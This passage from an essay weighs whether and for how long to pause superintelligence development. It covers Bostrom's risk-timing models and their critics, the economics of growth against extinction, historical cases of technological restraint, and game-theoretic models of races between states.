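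Competition makes the plan even harder. Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one the leading developer takes while it is still ahead of its rivals, because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But with leads of only a few months, a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to agree to stop or a government that could make them.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that his models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

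If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If governments ignore warnings about AI and nothing terrible happens, they may not listen next time. A campaign for a pause could also turn extreme, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

Other dangers come from developers who do not stop. Work could continue in secret, as Kurzweil feared, or move to less careful countries. If the rules exempted national security, development could move into the armed forces, with less public oversight. States might accuse one another of cheating, and talk of a pause could convince them that AI was important enough to race for.

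A pause that worked could also cause trouble. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, giving people little time to adjust. Bostrom calls this an overhang. Other dangers that better AI might have reduced would also last longer, and a halt could cause a recession. Badly designed rules might create paperwork without improving safety.

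Finally, Bostrom fears that enforcement could lead to a more totalitarian future, or that a short pause could gradually become a permanent ban. The pause could keep being extended, for example, if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would personally prefer to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single global authority would face less competition.

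A critic on LessWrong objected that much of the list describes failed pauses, and that the harm they do is not an argument against a successful one. This is a fair point about cheating and secret work, but governments cannot know in advance whether a pause will succeed. The list's main weakness is that Bostrom gives no probabilities. A 5 per cent chance that a pause becomes permanent would matter far less than a 50 per cent chance, so without them the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

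### Whose lives count

Most of the criticism concerned Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared it to the outlook of someone willing to kill anyone who stood between him and immortality. He said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future for a very small chance of living forever.

Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as one of several that deserve some influence, not as the whole truth, and that he thinks it worth working out what each implies. He also thought that governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and that any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile.

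Another commenter doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. He may be right, but it takes only a modest concern for future generations to change the result. One reader reran Bostrom's simplest model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would drop from about 19 to 6 per cent. (The same reader found a mistake in the LessWrong version, which gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year. Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

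The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want the world to continue after they die, for example, or to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient, who normally decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks, and that he was not saying who should make the decision.

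Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, is much angrier. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only exploring one perspective. This complaint is more persuasive because Bostrom told LessWrong readers that the impersonal analysis might never get done. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of death for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, but does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

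His demand for consent is reasonable, though it could let a fairly healthy majority vote for a long delay that dying people would have to accept. But the dying would be no worse off than if superintelligence had been impossible, while a failed launch would kill people who had voted against it.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk of universal death could also be read as the share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter objected that the simple model would then make it acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

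Bostrom answered that his later models take more into account, that unequal outcomes may be bad in themselves, and that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. The last answer would help defend a government that merely declined to intervene, but much less so a developer who launched the system that killed people.

The commenter cousin_it raised the possibility that a few powerful people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a fate worse than death. Bostrom's formula cannot represent this because it gives every year of life a positive value. Some risks that look worthwhile in his model would look much worse if it accounted for such outcomes.

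Others thought the model undervalued the alternatives. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and people could then wait much longer for it. Bostrom considers this in one scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, where a sudden fall in deaths to the level he expects after superintelligence lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the LessWrong discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies so that doctors might revive them later, would justify a slower approach.

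### The impersonal view

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that the universe could support an enormous number of happy people, and that every delay in settling it meant that some of them would never live. Even on a cautious estimate, he put the loss at about 100 trillion potential lives for each second of delay. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than haste, because a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would.

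If a civilisation could last a billion years, delaying it by one year would lose about a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add a hundredth of its value, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Bostrom therefore argued that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety far ahead of speed. He thought people with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of this conclusion.

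Such a long delay would not be sensible in practice, because humanity could die out while it waited. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, weighs this danger against the danger of launching. The calculation resembles Bostrom's but leaves out ordinary deaths and counts only threats to humanity as a whole. If those threats amount to 0.1 per cent a year, as Carlsmith suggests, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, the best wait is about 39 years, compared with 9 under Bostrom's formula.

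On the impersonal view, a pause that never ended could be almost as bad as extinction. If a pause cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of a permanent ban by two, it could do more harm than good. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore has an especially strong reason to want any pause to end reliably.

Many people also distrust calculations in which possible future lives outweigh everyone now alive. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally, so he is not simply defending the older view when he objects to Bostrom's recent paper. A government could give future generations some weight without letting their interests override all others.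 The rerun of Bostrom's model suggests that even this would usually justify waiting longer than he recommends.

### Growth against extinction

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction this wealth would justify. In his basic example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year that people use it. Society chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good. Waiting doesn't make AI any safer in this example, so there is no reason to delay the start.

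Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person spends in a year. Another year of AI is then worthwhile, because it adds 10 per cent to spending, while its 1 per cent risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6 per cent. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra money. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

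How long society should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a 10 per cent rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, society should use AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer and carry a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the value of a 10 per cent rise halves each time income doubles, society should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes would be 57 per cent higher and the total risk of extinction would be about 4 per cent.

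Economists have used both assumptions, and neither is unreasonable. Under the first, enough wealth could justify almost any risk of extinction. Under the second, even unlimited wealth would justify a single risk of no more than about 14 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Jones's example therefore doesn't settle how much risk to accept, but it does show that great wealth alone is a weak reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction.

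Longer life is a stronger reason to hurry than extra money. Bostrom, summarising Jones's work, notes that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces deaths, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. The case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine, and on how much of that medicine AI systems well short of superintelligence could provide.

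## Whether a technology can be held back

Working out the best length for a delay is pointless if nobody can delay the technology. More and McGinnis both opposed restrictions largely because they thought restrictions would fail, and many people now say that AI is inevitable. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, disagrees, arguing on a Carnegie Council podcast that technology results from deliberate human decisions. She is right, but many people make those decisions, and even if most of them decide against a technology, the rest may still develop it.

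### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the inevitability claim. A capability is something people can do, such as fly, rather than a particular machine. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and the limits of materials.

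Bostrom argues that neglected research gets easier as the rest of science advances. Eventually, better instruments and theories make the problem simple enough to solve with a tiny effort, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which became a working helicopter a few centuries later.

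Bostrom did not claim to have proved the conjecture. It would be false if people could never develop some capability however long they tried, or if they could develop one but never did. He also accepted that funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that people may never use a capability they have. The conjecture therefore doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order, and it would be consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2500.

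An argument that restraint is futile needs more than the conjecture:

1. If science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible.
2. Superintelligence is one of them.
3. Science will continue.
4. A delay that must eventually end is not worth having.

The first three steps may well be true, but the fourth is not. Even Bostrom's person-affecting calculations often favour waiting a few years if people use the time to reduce the risk. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, complains that people habitually treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. The conjecture is a much better objection to a ban than to a delay, because a ban would have to hold for as long as science continued.

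### Changing the order of arrival

Even if dangerous and protective technologies will both arrive eventually, people may be able to choose which comes first. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is that people should slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it.

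Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and each year in between carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Delaying the technology by five years or hastening the defence by five years would equally reduce the risk to about 10 per cent.

Sandberg thinks speeding up a protective technology is usually easier than delaying a dangerous one. Researchers welcome new funding but fight cuts. One willing funder can also start a protective project, while stopping a dangerous one may require everyone to agree. One of his examples is encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put in place before those computers can read today's secrets.

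Holding back a dangerous technology is difficult mainly because people can seldom tell in advance which technologies will prove dangerous and which protective. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

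AI safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI using people's judgements of its behaviour, partly so that it would do what people intended. The method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which brought much more money and competition into AI.

Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists knew before anyone built an atomic bomb that it would be extremely destructive, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, the fear of losing control of superintelligence comes from the superior intelligence that defines it. It is therefore easier to identify which technologies to slow down than which to speed up.

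Bostrom also considered an argument for starting dangerous research early, which the seminar handout *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets out. On this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because the supporting technologies are less advanced, so people will have more time to prepare. The argument may have been good when few people took superintelligence seriously, but it hardly applies now that a large effort is under way.

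### Recombinant DNA

The best-known voluntary halt in science began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In 1971 he planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their advice into rules for the research it funded.

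The moratorium lasted about seven months and did little harm beyond delaying some experiments. It had no inspectors, but few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists depended on public grants and had to publish to get credit. Even the later rules were hard to break secretly for long. In 1977 *Science* reported that a San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene had used a ring of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it.

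The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop when they expect to restart soon on terms they helped write, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a field.

### Research on more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. Some of it makes viruses spread more easily so that scientists can learn how they might evolve. Flu researchers halted some of this work for a year from January 2012, during a dispute over flu experiments on ferrets. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 of them continue.

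Officials could enforce the pause easily because they controlled the money, but it did not bind anyone with other funding. They also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project, partly based in Wuhan, that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and people still argue about that decision.

Some virologists thought the pause held back preparation for pandemics, while critics of the experiments doubted that they had ever helped to prevent one. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such grants. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until officials wrote a stricter policy. A government can evidently stop funding research quite quickly, but this one reversed its policy twice in about ten years.

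### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and nearly every state has joined. Joy found the convention encouraging, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17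 years after the convention took effect.

Violations were hard to detect because making vaccines requires much of the same equipment as making weapons. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss violators and expose American secrets.

The convention had some value. Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons, together with general political agreement, has reduced their spread. But the states that obeyed the convention gave up fairly little. American officials doubted the weapons were useful in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

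### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. More than 30 states have considered or begun a weapons programme, and most of them stopped. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may have civilian nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament. Sandberg thinks the basic secrets were impossible to keep, but that states could control materials and key components because a bomb is so hard to engineer. He adds that political pressure mattered more than law. Many countries that gave up the idea of building a bomb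 also had a substitute in the protection of American weapons.

Inspections missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and they did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. Countries also lost more by forgoing nuclear weapons than by forgoing biological ones, because a country without a bomb is easier to threaten. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it.

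The nuclear nonproliferation treaty succeeded in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it did not stop anyone from inventing them, and the leading countries went on to build thousands more. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so a superintelligence treaty that worked as well would still leave nine governments with superintelligence.

### Cloning and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, although the United States never passed a federal ban. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it produced no evidence.

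Sandberg attributes this success to very low demand. Cloned animals often have serious health problems, and most infertile couples have better options. If many people did want clones, detection would be difficult, since a cloned child would look like any other unless somebody compared the child's DNA with the donor's.

Editing embryos may be more tempting. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and he had used forged ethics documents. A journalist found the trial's registration just before He Jiankui revealed the births. A third edited baby was born to another couple in the trial in 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many scientists condemned the experiment. The editing did little for the children, because doctors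 could already prevent a father from passing on HIV.

The rules did not stop He Jiankui, but other scientists did not rush to follow him. Demand for embryo editing may be growing, however. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe. A norm can survive one violation of this kind because three edited children do not endanger everyone else.

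### Mirror life

The amino acids in living things are nearly all "left-handed", and the sugars in their DNA are "right-handed". A mirror organism would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. The bacteria might also have few natural predators and spread widely.

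The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence showed that doing so would be safe. Some of the scientists had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received public money for early work and gave up the goal. When the scientists issued the warning, they thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away.

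At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. The restraint at that point was voluntary, and a secret project would have been hard to spot. Scientists gave up little by holding back, because chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

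Mirror life is unusual because scientists objected before an industry depended on it, when stopping was still easy. It also fits differential development fairly well, since work on the useful molecules can continue while work on the organism is held back. But nobody yet knows how to make the organism, so this restraint has not been seriously tested.

### Grace's list and its critics

Grace challenges the inevitability claim more broadly. She points out that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. She also lists valuable ones that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and much medical research. For example, she writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills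 about 500,000 people a year.

Her colleagues call some of these cases "resisted technological temptations". AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* marks only three cases as investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

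AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier.

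These cases also suggest how restraint can sustain itself. Most technologies get cheaper as people build more of them. If the cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, as it has for solar panels, ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. When countries stopped building many reactors, they missed out on much of the experience that lowers costs, and nuclear power stayed expensive. Regulators also had little reason to relax the rules, because people would blame them for an accident but hardly thank them for cheap electricity.

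AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is that the people who held back may not have been giving up much themselves. Releasing a vaccine a month earlier could save thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money, and the benefits of cleaner air go to everyone rather than to the owner of a nuclear plant. If nobody could collect most of a technology's value, the people who held back were tempted by much less than the headline figure.

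AI companies can collect much more of the value they create. Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, argued in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation can stifle one industry for decades without a police state, as it did with American nuclear power. A commenter replied that AI's economic benefits are far easier to realise, because a company can train and sell a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. The reply is persuasive, because blocking an AI model may cancel profits expected the next year, rather than many years later as with a reactor.

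Grace's list also mixes very different outcomes. Some countries restricted nuclear power, while France embraced it. Her evidence is strong against the claim that people must build whatever is profitable, but weaker against the claim that someone will build it somewhere.

### Technologies that left no record

Historians are more likely to notice a technology that was built than one that was quietly dropped. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how common restraint is. His examples include radiological weapons and Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People who do hear of such projects often assume they would never have worked.

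Sometimes they would be right. Maas suggested that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but a reader replied that poor batteries were a much more likely cause. Anyone listing abandoned technologies can easily mistake failure for restraint unless they check why each project ended.

Secrecy creates the opposite bias by hiding violations. Until 1989, a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a fairly clean success, and other violations may still be undiscovered. The record is also short. Fifty years without a human clone would show only that people can delay human cloning for that long, which is consistent with the completion conjecture.

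### How superintelligence compares

The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to help restraint last.

| Case | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Forgone gains | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | Good, through publication | Small | Safer experiments |
| Dangerous virus research | Few laboratories | Good for federal grants | Disputed | Other virus research |
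| Biological weapons | Many states | Poor | Small for most states | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly few states | Fairly good | Large for some states | Protection by an ally |
| Human cloning | Few laboratories | Poor | Small | Other fertility treatment |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Poor | Small so far | Mirror molecules made chemically |

How little people lose by giving up a technology seems to matter most. Cloning and mirror life have stayed off limits even though violations would be hard to detect, whereas North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite inspections because it wanted one badly enough. Sandberg likewise thinks bans work when few people want the technology, when it needs large, visible facilities, or when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it.

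The small number of capable developers makes superintelligence easier to hold back, at least for now. In 2026 a handful of companies lead the field, largely because training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips. The number matters because restraint could fail if just one developer wrongly decided that its system was safe to launch. If each of five developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would launch would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With 100 developers it would be over 99 per cent. Cheaper training would therefore make restraint much harder, because more developers could enter the field.

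Large data centres are easy to find, but AI Impacts observes that one training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Better algorithms and stolen model weights are much easier to hide. A treaty on superintelligence could start out closer to nuclear arms control, where violations are easier to detect, and end up more like the Biological Weapons Convention, where they are harder to detect.

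The worst problem is that holding back AI would mean giving up gains more attractive than any given up in the successful cases. AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at about $100 billion shortly after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and far more is at stake now. Developers expect enormous profits, patients hope for cures, and in 2026 Trump refused a slowdown because of the contest with China.

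Grace has a good reply, though it works only for people who think the danger is great. If a superintelligence would probably kill its makers, it is worth nothing to them, and they don't need a treaty to stop them from building it. She compares it to machines so useless that nobody builds them. The forgone gain therefore depends partly on what people believe about the danger, which evidence could change. But a developer who puts the risk at 5 per cent may still think that a project others consider suicidal is a very good bet.

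A ban on superintelligence alone would leave people with substitutes, such as today's AI models and specialised systems for medicine and science, which could provide some of the same benefits. This makes a narrow ban much easier to accept than a halt to all AI development. But these substitutes would not reassure a government that expected a rival to build superintelligence, because weaker AI might be no defence against it.

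Past restraint never had to be perfect. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he examined was watertight, and the world survived the Soviet programme, He's experiment and North Korea's bomb. AI Impacts warns that even regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would be inadequate if a single AI system could endanger everyone. The historical record suggests that states could delay superintelligence for years, as long as few developers can build frontier models and the data centres are easy to find. It gives much less reason to think a permanent ban would work, because the ban would have to hold even after more developers could build these models and the data centres had become harder to find.

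## Whether rival states could agree to wait

Nearly all the companies that can build frontier models are American or Chinese, so a long delay would need both governments. Trump refused a slowdown in 2026 because of the contest with China, and opponents had already made the same objection to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which planned to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. The objection runs roughly like this:

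1. If one state waits and its rival does not, the rival will build superintelligence first.
2. The state that comes second will be at the rival's mercy.
3. Nobody can be sure that the rival will wait.
4. A state should therefore race, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

This is a good argument against waiting alone. Whether two states could wait together depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement.

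### A game between two states

Suppose that each of two states either races to build superintelligence or waits. If both wait, nothing changes and each scores 0. Winning the race safely is worth *W*, a disaster costs each state *D*, and *q* is the chance that a state racing alone causes one. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is better than mutual waiting only if

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

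If winning is worth 10 and disaster is worth −90, the limit is 10 per cent. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose also that a state loses 10 points if its rival wins safely, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that the risk is a little higher when both race because each hurries. The table gives one state's expected score at one risk below the limit and one above it.

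| Outcome | 5% risk from one racer, 8% from two | 15% risk from one racer, 20% from two |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 5 | −5 |
| This state waits while its rival races | −14 | −22 |
| Both race | −7.2 | −18 |

At the lower risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing scores 5 rather than 0 if the other waits, and −7.2 rather than −14 if the other races. Both therefore race and score −7.2, although both would have scored 0 by waiting. A promise to wait would do little to change this unless breaking it carried a penalty.

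At the higher risk, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. A state that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because racing alone would score −5. A state that expects its rival to race should also race, because racing would score −18 and waiting −22. With these numbers, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to wait. The third step of the objection is too weak to support the fourth, because a state in a stag hunt doesn't need to be sure of its rival to have reason to wait.

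Inspections would help in both games. In the stag hunt, they only have to reassure each state that the other is waiting, but in the prisoner's dilemma they have to detect cheating early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. If they can do that, a state gains by cheating at the lower risk only when the chance of discovery is below about 41 per cent.

Governments may also disagree about how dangerous racing is, and therefore about whether to wait if the other does. Suppose one government puts the risk from a single state racing alone at 5 per cent and the other puts it at 15 per cent. The second would wait if it trusted the first to wait, but the first gains by racing, so both race. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore help more than a treaty that only one of them wants to keep.

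### When a moratorium serves each state

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven, use a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium can be in each state's interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In their model, one state is usually ahead of the other. A state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses runs no risk but loses speed. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *A*, where *A* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if coming first makes no difference to 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

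*C* ≥ (*A* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*A* / 0.15) × (*e*^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *P* − 1

*P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether, and with what capability, anyone can build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

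| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*A* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A moratorium is therefore easier to sustain when coming second is bearable and neither state is sure that a sprint would succeed.

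The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it should pause even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 1.4. The follower should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. It suggests that American officials who worry about China have reason to, even if America is comfortably ahead.

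The paper lists several limits of its model. It includes only two states, which each move once and can only race or pause. Both states also consider a catastrophe equally bad. Real governments face domestic pressures too, and a president with an election in four years may not do what is best for the country over 20.

A bigger problem is that a state in this model can pause and still win. If both pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. In the simpler game, where nobody builds it if both states wait, a 15 per cent risk would deter a lone racer only if disaster were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good. That threshold is still fairly low for anyone who takes extinction seriously, but it is much higher than 1.6.

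Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the 2023 pause letter, American polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The threshold depends on what leaders believe, and polls of Americans are poor evidence of Xi Jinping's views.

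### When knowing more makes a race worse

Their model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and none can choose to stop. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and the more careful it was, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

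Adding teams can increase the danger, as can hostility between them and, more surprisingly, knowledge of one another's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, that losing is as bad for them as a disaster, and that their skill can vary as widely as their caution. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each does best by accepting a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If both know exactly how skilled they both are, the average risk rises to about 67 per cent. A team that knows it is only just ahead has to give up nearly all its caution to stay ahead. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more cautious, but close races are common enough that the average risk still rises.

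This result could complicate inspections, since checking a rival's laboratories may reveal how much progress the rival has made. But it applies to teams that are already racing. Two states that had agreed to wait would mainly need to know whether the other had really stopped, and knowing this would make waiting safer. A good inspection system would show each state whether its rival was complying while revealing as little as possible about the rival's best models and methods.

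### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no state would let a rival win the race to superintelligence unopposed. A state that feared a rival was close to dominance could sabotage the rival's training runs with covert cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

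"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage their projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The idea is attractive because it requires no trust or treaty. To make deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

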